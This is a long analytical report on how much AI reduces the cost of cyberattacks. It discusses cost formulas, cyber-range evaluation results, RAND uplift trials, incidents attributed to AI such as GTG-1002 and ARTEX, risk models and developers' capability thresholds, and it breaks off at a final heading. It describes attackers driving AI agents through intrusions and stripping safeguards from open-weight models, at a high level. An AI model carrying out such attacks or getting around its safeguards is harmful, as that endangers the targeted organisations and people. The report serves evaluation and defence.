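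Rodriguez and colleagues published a heat map that shades each stage of six attack types according to how much AI might reduce its cost. Defenders can use the shading to decide where to look first, but they cannot calculate the saving on a whole attack from it, because the paper includes no numerical score or formula for calculating one.

Google DeepMind came closer in its report on Gemini 3 Pro. It says its cyber tests aim to estimate the average cost reduction the model would offer attackers, but it reports the results as the number of challenges solved. Multiplying the company's estimated cost of each phase by the share it thought AI could foreseeably automate would give a saving in dollars, but for a future system rather than Gemini 3 Pro. Estimating the saving from a particular model would also require a rule for converting a result such as "11 of 12 hard challenges solved" into a percentage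 of the work.

### From one stage to the whole attack

Even without such a rule, the shares from Google DeepMind's expert survey show how much a cheaper stage could save. Suppose stage *i* accounts for a share *sᵢ* of the original cost, and AI makes it *rᵢ* times cheaper. The stage now costs *sᵢ*/*rᵢ* of the original total. Adding up the stages gives the new cost as a fraction of the old one, so the whole attack becomes this many times cheaper:

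1 / Σ(*sᵢ*/*rᵢ*)

For any stage that AI does not affect, *rᵢ* is 1.

Weaponisation accounted for about 36% of an attack's cost on average. If it became ten times cheaper, it would cost 3.6% of the original total and the other stages would still cost 64%, so the whole attack would cost about 32% less.

The table applies the formula to other cases, with the survey's shares scaled to add up to exactly 100%.

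| What AI makes cheaper | Fall in total cost | Times cheaper overall |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, by ten times | 3% | 1.03 |
| Weaponisation, by ten times | 32% | 1.5 |
| Weaponisation, which becomes free | 36% | 1.6 |
| Weaponisation and reconnaissance, by ten times | 49% | 2.0 |
| Everything except actions on objectives, by ten times | 74% | 3.9 |
| Everything, by ten times | 90% | 10 |

Once AI has cut the cost of weaponisation to a tenth, eliminating the rest saves only another four percentage points of the attack's total cost. Modest help with a second expensive stage saves the attacker more.

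If AI leaves a stage untouched, and that stage makes up a share *s* of the attack's original cost, AI can cut the total cost by at most a factor of 1/*s*. For actions on objectives, whose share is 17.5%, the limit is a factor of 5.7, even if every other stage becomes free. This is Amdahl's law, which in computing limits how much a program speeds up when only part of it runs faster.

The bottlenecks also change. If weaponisation cost a tenth as much, it would make up only 5% of the new total. Reconnaissance would become the largest stage at 28%, and exploitation and delivery, which both averaged less than 10% before, would rise to 14% and 12%. An evaluator who kept using the old shares would concentrate on weaponisation, even though it would no longer hold attackers back much.

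The 32% is an average over very different attacks. SolarWinds would have cost at most about 3% less, because nearly all of its budget went to actions on objectives. An attack with 70% of its budget in weaponisation would have cost 63% less.

The calculation also covers only the labour and expenses of one successful attack, which is all the survey measured. Suppose AI cuts the cost of weaponisation to a tenth and doubles the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the attacker has to start from scratch after each failure, the cost per success falls by 66%, and the higher success rate contributes more to that fall than cheaper weaponisation does.

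### When attackers switch methods

A fixed basket understates how much attackers save when some methods become cheaper, because attackers can switch to those methods. Economists call this error substitution bias. In consumer prices, for example, some shoppers buy chicken when beef becomes expensive, so an index that assumes they keep buying beef overstates the rise in their living costs.

Suppose criminals can steal a company's files by phishing for $10,000 or by developing an exploit for $40,000. They use phishing in 90% of attacks and the exploit in the other 10%, where phishing won't work. AI then cuts the cost of the exploit by 95%, to $2,000, and leaves the cost of phishing unchanged. The average cost reduction, weighted by how often criminals used each method before the change, is 9.5%. But a criminal who switches from phishing to the exploit now pays $2,000 instead of $10,000, which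 is 80% less.

Rodriguez and colleagues plan to update the basket because they expect attackers to adapt, but weights based on observed attacks can change only after attackers have adapted.

A better basket would contain goals instead of methods. One item might be "copy the design files of a 200-person manufacturer", priced at the cost of the cheapest known route. In the example, that price falls from $10,000 to $2,000 as soon as the exploit becomes cheap, even if no one has used it yet. Haga and colleagues' lists of alternatives would suit this basket.

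Other errors can overstate how much AI lowers the cost. Google DeepMind's basket favours attacks that AI was likely to help with, so it may exaggerate the average saving. Estimates based on last year's defences also leave out how defenders respond. If exploits become cheap and companies start patching within hours, an exploit for a two-month-old flaw will reach fewer targets, and the cost of each success will rise again.

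### What attacks have cost in tests

Several evaluators have measured what a model costs to run during an attack. Help Net Security and Engadget report AISI's figures for Zero Energy. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives costs for The Last Ones, including those of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Wizwand, a site that tracks benchmark results, lists costs for CAI, an open-source framework for building AI security agents, on its page *Capture The Flag on CTF challenges all categories*.

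| Test | Cost of running the AI | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 median; about $50 for the fastest run | None reported |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | $429 median | None reported |
| The Last Ones, one run of 100 million tokens | $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6; $46 for GLM-5.2; $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 20 hours for the complete attack |
| Five-step attack on AISI's own cloud test environment | Under £150 | No cost reported |
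| RAND's challenges, Claude Code | Under $20 for the whole set | Up to eight hours; nearly everyone failed the harder attacks |
| A set of CTFs, CAI | $109 | $17,218 |

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every run, so its median cost per attempt, $168, is also its median cost per success. That would pay for about 40 minutes of an expert's work at the $2,000 a day assumed in Google DeepMind's survey. An attacker's average cost over many runs could be higher than the median if a few runs were very long.

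The figures for The Last Ones differ because they give the price of an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32 and then stalled, so the $46 spent on it did not produce a complete attack. The cost per success is infinite for a model that never succeeds, even if its tokens are cheap.

But a very cheap model can be cost-effective even if it rarely succeeds. If DeepSeek V4-Pro could take over some other network once in every 100 runs at $1.19 each, it would cost $119 per success, less than GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. Whether an attacker could use such a model depends on the last term in the cost formula, because a hundred attempts on a company's live network would probably attract attention, unlike attempts on a private copy of some software.

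Costs are easier to compare on tasks that both models solve every time. AISI found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per such task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model of similar ability released five months later, cost $0.28. In a second comparison, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These figures use advertised prices, and AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so an attacker's bill could differ. Even so, a 45-fold drop in five months suggests that tokens will soon be a minor expense for attacks at that level. In the Pellow example, free tokens would reduce the total cost only from $2,400 to $2,100.

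Finding a route can also cost much more than the run that finds it. In AISI's exercise on its own cloud environment, one model found the five-step attack for under £150, but the whole project, which compared several models, used up to £1,000 of tokens. An attacker who doesn't know which model will succeed may have to pay for the unsuccessful ones too.

Newer models can be cheaper to use even when token prices stay the same. Assuming identical token prices, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on FrontierCyber cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI reports that Astra also used far fewer output tokens in OpenAI's test of recent V8 flaws. Irregular's comparison leaves out failed runs, and including them also favours Astra. It solved 86 challenges to Sol's 34, so if both models had spent the same total, Astra would have spent 60% less per solved challenge.

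### Why CAI's average saving is misleading

Only the CAI figures in the table include a human cost in dollars, and they imply that the agent was about 158 times cheaper. The human cost assumes 355 hours of work at about $48 an hour. At the salary in the Google DeepMind survey, the same hours would cost about $89,000, and that change alone would raise the ratio to more than 800.

The average also hides a large difference between skills. Wizwand's *Capture The Flag on CTF challenges pwn category* gives separate results for "pwn" challenges, which usually involve exploiting memory flaws in a program. If the overall set includes these challenges, as the titles suggest, subtracting them gives the results for the rest.

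| Challenges | Human time | CAI time | Human cost | CAI cost | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pwn | 21.5 hours | 27.6 hours | $1,042 | $93 | 11 |
| All others | 333.5 hours | 3.6 hours | $16,176 | $16 | About 1,000 |
| All | 355 hours | 31.3 hours | $17,218 | $109 | 158 |

On pwn challenges, CAI was slower than the humans but 11 times cheaper. On the other challenges, it was about 90 times faster and 1,000 times cheaper. Pwn challenges therefore made up 6% of the human cost but 85% of CAI's. As in the stage calculation, once AI has made nearly everything else very cheap, the task it is worst at accounts for most of the remaining cost. Making the other challenges free would save only another $16.

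The mix of skills in a challenge set depends on what the organisers chose to include, and a real attack may need a different mix. An attacker who mainly needs exploits for memory flaws would probably see a saving closer to 11-fold than 158-fold, and would wait slightly longer for the result.

### Why the running cost is not the saving

Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. In a passage Mathur quotes, AISI describes work that the $168 does not cover. An attacker would have to deal with the model's safeguards and monitoring, use it to get into the network, and avoid or outpace any security team. Each step could add labour, failed attempts or a risk of getting caught.

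How much AI saves an attacker depends as much on the attacker's alternative as on the cost of running the model. If somebody already sells a working exploit for $500, a model that develops one for $100 saves the attacker $400, even if the same work would take an expert several weeks. An evaluator can measure the cost of running the model on its own, but measuring the saving requires comparing people who have AI with similar people who don't.

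Few such trials exist for cyberattacks. Meta's 2024 exercise had no separate group without AI. The RAND trial had one, but it used models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Aguirre and colleagues report that AI access raised the completion rate on RAND's easiest attack chain by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither speed difference was statistically significant. The speed comparison may understate how much AI helped novices, because any weaker novices who finished only with its help would have lowered the AI group's average speed.

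Converting an 18-point gain in completion rate into a cost saving requires the completion rate without AI. If the rate rises from 20% to 38%, the average number of attempts per success falls from 5 to 2.6, a saving of 47%. If it rises from 60% to 78%, the saving is only 23%. Almost nobody succeeded on the harder chains, so there is little basis for estimating the original cost of a success. A model that enabled novices to finish those chains would provide capability uplift, which a percentage saving cannot express.

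The lack of statistical significance doesn't show that the saving was zero. If half of the 157 participants were novices, each novice group had about 39 people, and the margin of error on the difference in their completion rates would be roughly 20 percentage points either way. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% with 80% power takes nearly 400 people in each group.

AI helped RAND's novices most with the first questions in each attack chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. In the cost formula, this would mainly reduce the one-off labour of learning how to start. Safeguards hindered this uplift, since 40% of the participants whose requests were refused needed three or more follow-up requests. The trial therefore measured uplift from models with safeguards, and an attacker using an open-weight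 model without them might save more.

Competition results suggest the opposite about who benefits. Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day contest of 36 challenges. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less-skilled ones. But Hack The Box did not randomly assign teams to use AI, and inexperienced teams that chose agents may have differed from those that did not. RAND's study is therefore better evidence of cause and effect.

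The way people used AI could also explain the disagreement. An inexperienced person can follow a chatbot's explanation one step at a time, but may not notice when an agent has spent an hour on the wrong approach. If so, inexperienced people's disadvantage should shrink as agents need less direction. In RAND's later test with Claude Code, Sperisen and colleagues used simple prompts that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge. The attack still needed a person, mostly to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

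In the same test, one agent saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the target. Evaluators need to reset every machine between runs, or they will underestimate the cost of an attack by the later model. Real attackers may make similar savings on systems that a company has not fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one novice for almost a year. The novice used CAI on a reconstructed competition, and the researchers compared the results with those of 29 people who had entered the year before. With only one participant, the comparison can't separate the effect of CAI from the effects of the novice's talent and practice over the year. The logs and field notes are more useful for seeing where a beginner gets stuck.

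A trial to measure cost would need three randomly assigned groups: one without AI, one with a chatbot and one with an agent. Researchers would record each person's hours, tokens, successes and alerts triggered on a monitored range, then calculate the cost per success at several wages. With 400 people in each group working for eight hours at $50 an hour, wages alone would cost $480,000.

Repeating all of that for every new model would be too slow and expensive. But people without AI do not improve when a developer releases a new model, so researchers could reuse the no-AI group's results and recruit only a new agent group. The new recruits might be more skilled than the old ones, however, or the challenges might have leaked. Adding a small no-AI group to each round would help researchers check for both.

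## Whether cheaper attacks mean more harm

If AI halves the cost of an attack, attackers might carry out twice as many, or about the same number as before. It depends on whether cost was holding them back, and on how well defenders use the same technology. Rodriguez and colleagues expect a large effect. They argue that slow, skilled work such as vulnerability research has kept complex attacks mostly in the hands of well-resourced groups, and that AI could remove this barrier by automating the work. Their "cost collapse" argument leads to more harm only if four claims are true:

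- Cost and lack of skill have limited serious attacks.
- AI lowers both at the stages that limit attackers.
- Attackers can obtain and use AI that is good enough.
- Defenders do not gain as much, or as fast.

Attacks should then become more frequent, more severe or both.

### Whether cost and skill limit attacks

In Google DeepMind's expert survey, weaponisation alone cost an average of $206,700, which few criminals could spend on one attempt. But the survey covered thirteen famous attacks, and ordinary crime is far cheaper. Someone who already sends thousands of phishing emails for almost nothing gains little if AI makes them even cheaper. They may instead lack victims who can pay, or a safe way to launder the money.

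The Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* starts from the premise that if attackers carry out 1,000 attacks of some kind each week, something must be stopping them from carrying out 2,000. It could be a rate-limiting step, which gets much harder the more often attackers do it. Ransomware gangs, for example, may struggle to find more vulnerable companies. It could also be a thermostatic effect, where a rise in attacks provokes a reaction, such as arrests or retaliation, that pushes the number back down.

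Attackers can face different limits even within one type of attack. In the simplest denial-of-service attack, a network of hijacked machines floods the target with traffic. The institute expects AI to add little to this attack, because it depends on the supply of easily hijacked machines and of profitable, unprotected targets. In a subtler version, the attacker imitates real visitors, for example by filling in a website's forms to overload its database. This requires a separate script for each website, and AI makes such scripts much cheaper to write.

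Cost and skill therefore limit some attacks much more than others. Rodriguez and colleagues' claim is strongest for attacks that need rare expertise or custom work for each target, and weakest for mass-produced crime.

### When a cheaper step leads to more attacks

The institute concludes that an advance in AI will significantly increase attacks of a given kind if the advance helps with every rate-limiting step, no important thermostatic effect is holding attacks back, and defenders do not gain as much as attackers.

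Suppose a ransomware gang can find 40 suitable companies a month, break into 5 and negotiate with 8. Break-ins are the limit, so the gang extorts 5 companies a month. If an AI agent lets it break into all 40, it extorts only 8, because it can't negotiate with more. If AI takes over the negotiation too, the gang can extort up to 40, the number of companies it can find.

At least one real gang seems to have run out of negotiators. In October 2026, an American company agreed to pay a ransom and the criminals replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently," according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge*. However, a gang can harm more victims than it has time to collect from. If it breaks into 40 companies and collects from 8, it may have damaged all 40, and a victim waiting for a reply may be unable to work.

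The tests in earlier sections do not cover negotiation or money laundering. The institute criticises Google DeepMind's analysis for leaving out these "softer" skills and for not considering how attackers and defenders adjust to each other. The omission matters most for crime, because a spy who copies a document has already achieved the goal and has no money to launder.

Attacks could still increase even if one of the institute's conditions is not met. A gang that runs out of victims for one method could switch to another, and arrests might slow the growth without stopping it. The conditions also cover only the number of attacks, so they do not account for a rise in the damage each attack does.

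The institute's forecasts have held up less well than its conditions. It thought a substantial rise in phishing attacks that spread through a company's network might require AI as capable as a typical human expert at most everyday tasks, partly because moving between machines was difficult. Models have since done this unaided on AISI's ranges.

### The stages where attackers use AI

AI can remove a bottleneck only if attackers use it there. The accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 give some idea of whether they do. This table uses figures from Guru and colleagues and adds the closest kill chain stage.

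| What the user sought help with | Closest kill chain stage | Share of 832 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Developing malware and other tools | Weaponisation | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | Several | 65% |
| Collecting data from a victim's machine | Actions on objectives | 56% |
| Disabling or weakening defences | Several | 55% |
| Moving between machines | Actions on objectives | 6.5% |

Attackers most often asked Claude for help with weaponisation, the most expensive stage in Google DeepMind's survey. This supports the claim that attackers are using AI on a real bottleneck. They rarely used Claude to move through a network, but those who did had higher risk scores on average.

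In the second half of the year, developing tools became less common, while looking up accounts on a victim's network and automating data theft became more common. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the rise. The risk rating also includes how much the model contributed to the harm, so a more capable Claude could have raised it even if attackers' requests had stayed the same.

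The espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 (GTG-1002) is the clearest case of AI working across nearly all the stages. The attackers connected Claude Code to open-source security-testing tools so it could run attacks itself. Their methods covered 13 of the 14 tactics then in ATT&CK, and they compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The evidence that AI did much of the work is strong, because Anthropic could examine how the attackers used its model. There is much weaker evidence about whether a skilled team could have done the same without AI, or how much longer that would have taken.

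### Whether attackers can get capable models

The Astra models solved Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards switched off, and ordinary users can't switch them off. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now block requests such as ransomware development in real time. If such safeguards worked reliably, criminals couldn't use the best closed models for attacks.

They can get around this with open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards and run it unobserved. In July 2026, AISI found that the leading open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on its cyber tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models from February, but on AISI's ranges it only matched a model from the previous November. AISI treats the range results as weaker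 evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

Open models can lag by fewer months without being closer in ability, because closed models have also been improving faster. AISI first estimated that the cyber time horizon doubles every eight months. At that rate, a model six to ten months behind would have 42% to 59% of the frontier's horizon. AISI later estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, at which a model four to seven months behind would have 36% to 55%.

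A company like Pellow, though, becomes vulnerable once criminals can run a model good enough to break into its network, however far ahead the frontier is by then. If the lag stays the same, an open model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027, but this is only an extrapolation. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

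Attackers may not need to wait for such a model. ARTEX, a network-testing tool, connects AI agents to an existing scanner and works with various language models. Its developer released it in July 2026, and criminals soon adopted it, according to TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools*. The developer later withdrew the code, but copies were already circulating. The security company Censys found about 1,500 installations online, roughly 10% of them on machines that also ran another tool often used in attacks. Many of the others may belong to researchers or legitimate testers.

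A model that fails on a range may still be useful to attackers. GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11 of The Last Ones, where it had to attack a given network without help. A criminal using the model could look for an easier network and take over when the model got stuck.

### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders have some advantages when they use the same models as attackers. A company can give a model its own source code, test its network repeatedly without fear of arrest, and use the newest closed models months before criminals have an equivalent. Running GPT-6.2 Astra would cost Pellow about as much as it costs an intruder. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, has built its own AI system for testing networks. Its *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* argues that defenders who adopt AI systematically "can gain real ground",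 and that the outcome depends on how quickly they adopt it.

But defenders have bottlenecks too. Someone has to find a flaw, write a patch and install it on every affected machine, and AI may speed up the first two steps much more than the third. In October 2026, researchers used AI to find long-hidden flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. European governments took websites offline. Canada also shut some down to install patches, according to BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada's military export system, government says*. Attackers now knew where to look, and each organisation still had to update its own servers.

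A simple model shows why installation speed matters. Suppose companies install a patch after *M* days on average, at a steady rate, and an attacker needs *E* days to turn the published patch into an exploit. The share of companies still exposed when the exploit is ready is:

e^(−*E*/*M*)

If the attacker's time and the average patching time are both 20 days, 37% of companies are still exposed. If AI cuts the attacker's time to 2 days and companies patch no faster, the share rises to 90%. Halving the average patching time to 10 days lowers the share only to 82%. Companies would have to patch in 2 days on average to return it to 37%. Faster patching does not help against zero-days.

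Limited evidence suggests that defenders have adopted AI slowly. In BCG's *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Are Outpacing Defense Capabilities* (2025), only 7% of 500 senior leaders said their companies had deployed AI-enabled defences, although 88% planned to. Only 5% had significantly increased their cybersecurity budgets because of AI. BCG is a consultancy with an interest in selling advice on the problem. The survey is also a year old, so the share of companies using these defences is probably higher now. The survey doesn't show whether the tools worked.

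Responding to an attack takes time as well. Some intrusions with ARTEX went from first targeting a victim to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to an FBI notice quoted in Human Events' *EU hit by cyber attack after FBI warning*. The European Commission took four days to confirm an attack it had already detected. These may have been different kinds of intrusion, and the FBI's figure describes the fast ones. But a defence will often come too late if it depends on people who need several days to reach a conclusion.

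Skilled investigators are also in short supply. On 29 October, the Israeli company Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had in the first half of the year, its chief executive told Reuters. The NCSC's Peter Haigh urged companies to fix flaws within hours but acknowledged that none of his advice was new, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Many companies already know what to do but probably lack staff, money or the willingness to interrupt their services.

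The claim that defenders gain less therefore looks right for now, mainly because they are slow to act on what AI finds. That may change, because attackers can't reuse an old flaw at a company that has fixed it, and companies that automate patching could close much of the gap. A small company with no security staff will probably benefit last, unless its suppliers install the patches for it.

### AI-assisted attacks on governments

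In October and November 2026, attackers disrupted or breached systems at the European Commission, Canada's foreign ministry and the UK's welfare and pensions department. Officials blamed AI in all three cases, but more firmly in some than in others.

The Commission's statement is the firmest. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said an investigation had confirmed "an AI generated cyber campaign" that misused a publicly available tool, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). He did not name the tool or the attackers, but Politico reported that CERT-EU had detected ARTEX. The attack affected staff systems for payroll information, leave and medical claims. Regnier linked AI to finding vulnerabilities in particular, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems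 Offline*. That would place AI's role early in the attack, but what it did once the attackers were inside remains largely unclear.

Canada was more cautious. On 25 November, its foreign ministry discovered a breach of its online export permit system that affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents. The foreign minister said the wider activity on government networks "appears to be" the work of attackers using AI-enabled tools, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). The government also said that many of the techniques and vulnerabilities were well known, and that AI helped attackers find and use them faster. If so, AI mainly provided throughput uplift.

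There is less public evidence for the British case. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools had enabled the attack, which forced some services offline, but his statement doesn't show which stages AI carried out.

News reports can make AI's role in attacks look better established than it is. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) lists the Canadian breach alongside incidents at a US financial crime agency and several Czech government portals, but gives no evidence that AI was involved in the US or Czech incidents. Canada did not link its breach to the European or British incidents.

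Even proof that attackers used AI does not show that the attack would have failed without it. Once it is safe, governments could help settle this by publishing timelines that show how long the attackers spent at each stage and how many systems they worked on at once. An intruder who tests 500 servers in an hour and adapts to each one is probably using an agent, while one who spends a week on a single server could be a person.

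### More attacks or worse ones

If cheaper attacks lead to more attacks, companies that respond to incidents should see the increase. Reuters surveyed 16 cyber incident response, technology and insurance firms about October 2026, a month the industry now calls "Black October". Eleven of the firms named in The Business Times reported how much the number of incidents or attacks had changed. Their answers ranged from no change at Sophos and Huntress to a tripling at Sygnia, with a median increase of about two-thirds. The firms used different baselines, so the median is only a rough guide.

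An increase that large is hard to dismiss, but AI may not explain all of it. The PHP flaws became public in the same month and could have attracted attackers who used no AI. Victims turned away by one firm may also have called another and been counted twice. A better test would follow the same firms for a year and compare attacks that show signs of automation with those that don't.

The evidence on severity is mixed. Rapid7 handled 41% more incidents than in October 2025, but about the same number of severe ones. But hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October. If a typical incident costs $1 million, that theft did as much damage as 6,000 of them. Total harm can therefore rise sharply in a month when the number of incidents barely changes, or fall when it doubles.

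### Novices, criminals and states

Capability uplift and throughput uplift affect attackers differently, because different things hold them back.

| Attacker | Main limits | Most likely effect of AI | What could still hold them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Skill | Capability uplift | Getting caught; not knowing what to do with the access |
| Criminal group | Labour, suitable victims | Throughput uplift | Negotiating and laundering money |
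| State | Scarce experts, fear of exposure | Throughput uplift | Retaliation |

The strongest evidence that AI can help novices carry out attacks is RAND's retest, in which Claude Code solved attack challenges with prompts that needed no real cyber knowledge. The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets. But a novice who breaks into Pellow may not recognise the lens designs as valuable or know anyone who would buy them. Many new attackers could therefore cause a lot of disruption but not much more of the most serious harm.

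Criminal groups already have the contacts and experience to profit from an attack, so the ability to attack more targets is worth more to them. The FBI's examples include thefts from South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people, and an attack on a cloud backup service that led to attempts to log in to more than 2,250 of its customers' accounts. That single compromise gave the attackers thousands of new targets, more than a small group could work through by hand.

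States have long been able to carry out sophisticated attacks, but even they have a limited number of experts. GTG-1002 shows how an agent could let a small team run many espionage operations at once. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft has also found hackers linked to China and North Korea using ARTEX, which is a little surprising because such groups could build their own tools. They may use it because it is cheap, or because its popularity makes attacks harder to trace.

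A large enough increase in throughput can have the same effect as an increase in capability. A criminal group that can search ten companies' networks by hand might never find one that supplies a power station. If it can search 10,000, it probably will, and it could then threaten a target once thought to be at risk only from states. Evaluators who find only throughput uplift shouldn't assume that the most serious attacks will stay out of criminals' reach.

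### A model of the risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* replaces these general claims with estimates. The research organisation SaferAI led the work, which covers nine attack scenarios ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers began with Google DeepMind's seven attack types, but found that types such as phishing describe only one step of an attack. They built complete scenarios instead, each with an attacker, a target and a method. The expected harm from a scenario in a year is:

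*N* × *A* × *P* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of attackers, *A* is the number of attempts each makes per year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *D* is the damage from each success. The researchers calculate *P* by multiplying the chances of success at each necessary ATT&CK tactic, assuming that the attacker has succeeded at the one before. They estimate every quantity first without AI, then with models that can solve benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. A computer draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges to show how uncertain the total is.

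Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If AI raises all four quantities by 50%, the harm rises to about $506 million, because the increases multiply. Modest increases in several of these quantities can therefore add more harm than a large increase in one.

In the model, AI at the level of autumn 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. Harm rose further when the researchers assumed an AI that could reliably solve every task in their two benchmarks. None of the four quantities consistently drove the increase. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because attackers risk detection by police and lack the infrastructure for more attacks. The Golden Gate Institute describes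 limits of this kind.

The estimated harm fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. This is hard to reconcile with GTG-1002, and may be partly an artefact of how the estimates were made. Human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and language models simulating experts supplied the rest. The models' stated reasoning was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges also tended to be narrower than those in the original estimates, which lowered the averages by excluding some very high values.

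In the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Small disagreements multiply, just as small increases do. If one group's figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each half the other's, its estimate of total harm will be an eighth as large. The human experts predicted a much larger rise in harm than the simulated experts, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

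The model also leaves out two parts of the cost-collapse argument by assuming that attackers have full access to the AI and that defenders do not respond. In the example, if better defences kept the success rate at 5% while the other three quantities rose by half, the harm would be about $338 million instead of $506 million. If safeguards also kept a third of the groups from getting a capable model, the harm would be lower still. The researchers say they could add both effects to the model, and advise against using their current figures to make decisions.

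Multiplying probabilities also leaves out rate-limiting steps. In the formula, doubling the chance of a successful break-in doubles the harm. But for the ransomware gang that can negotiate with only eight companies a month, doubling that chance might raise the number of payments only from five to eight. One remedy would be to cap the number of successes that each group can exploit, and ask experts how far AI would raise the cap.

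Some of the estimates can now be checked, because the baseline relies mostly on data from before attackers widely used AI and the incident response firms have counts for October 2026. SaferAI could ask the firms to sort their cases into its nine scenarios and compare the changes with its predictions. A large rise in espionage or in attacks on big companies would show that the two predicted falls were wrong, though one month of data would not be enough to validate the model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), uses the same kind of probability model, a Bayesian network, so the same data could improve its estimates.

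## Using the results to set safeguards and defences

Developers have to choose a model's safeguards before anyone can count the attacks the model leads to. Large developers therefore set capability thresholds in advance and use test results to judge whether a new model has reached one. They base their thresholds on different criteria, so the same results could put a model above one developer's threshold and below another's.

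### The developers' thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has one cyber threshold, which Google calls a Critical Capability Level. A model reaches this threshold if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale".

OpenAI sets two thresholds for cyber capability. In the April 2025 wording, a model reaches the lower one, High, if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. A model reaches the higher one, Critical, if it meets either of two conditions, one about exploits and the other about whole attacks.

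| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Framed by | What stage-level tests can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help attackers enough to add severe expected harm | Expected harm | How much the model might save attackers at each stage |
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks that stop attackers from scaling up | Bottlenecks | Whether the model can do the work of a bottleneck stage |
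| OpenAI, Critical (exploits) | Find unknown flaws of every severity and build working exploits for them, unaided, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | One skill | Most of what the condition requires, if the targets are realistic |
| OpenAI, Critical (whole attacks) | Devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets, given only a general goal | End-to-end ability | Why a model fails, but not that it would succeed |

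Anthropic is harder to place in this table because its 2025 policy had no formal cyber threshold and listed cyber operations as a capability to keep investigating. It has since committed to publishing Risk Reports on its models, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a researcher at the policy institute GovAI.

None of the thresholds mentions the cost of an attack. Google comes closest in practice, because Google DeepMind uses estimated cost reductions to interpret its tests. But its published reason for keeping Gemini 3 Pro below the threshold was that the model completed none of 13 multi-stage challenges. That result shows what the model can do alone, while the threshold is about how much it helps people. A model that made only reconnaissance and weaponisation ten times cheaper would halve the cost of an average attack in Google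 DeepMind's survey, even if it never completed an attack itself. Thirteen challenges is also a small sample, since a model with a one-in-five chance of solving each would still fail all of them about 5% of the time.

Google also uses two baselines. It measures uplift against a world without generative AI, so a model can reach the threshold even if attackers already get the same help from a rival's model. But when Google decides whether to release the model, it considers what other public models can do. If one is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google judges the added risk of its own release to be low.

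This reasoning makes sense for a single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. An open-weight model at the threshold would weaken the case for safeguards on all the others. If open models stay as far behind as they are now, one as capable as Astra could appear in early 2027.

### The inability argument

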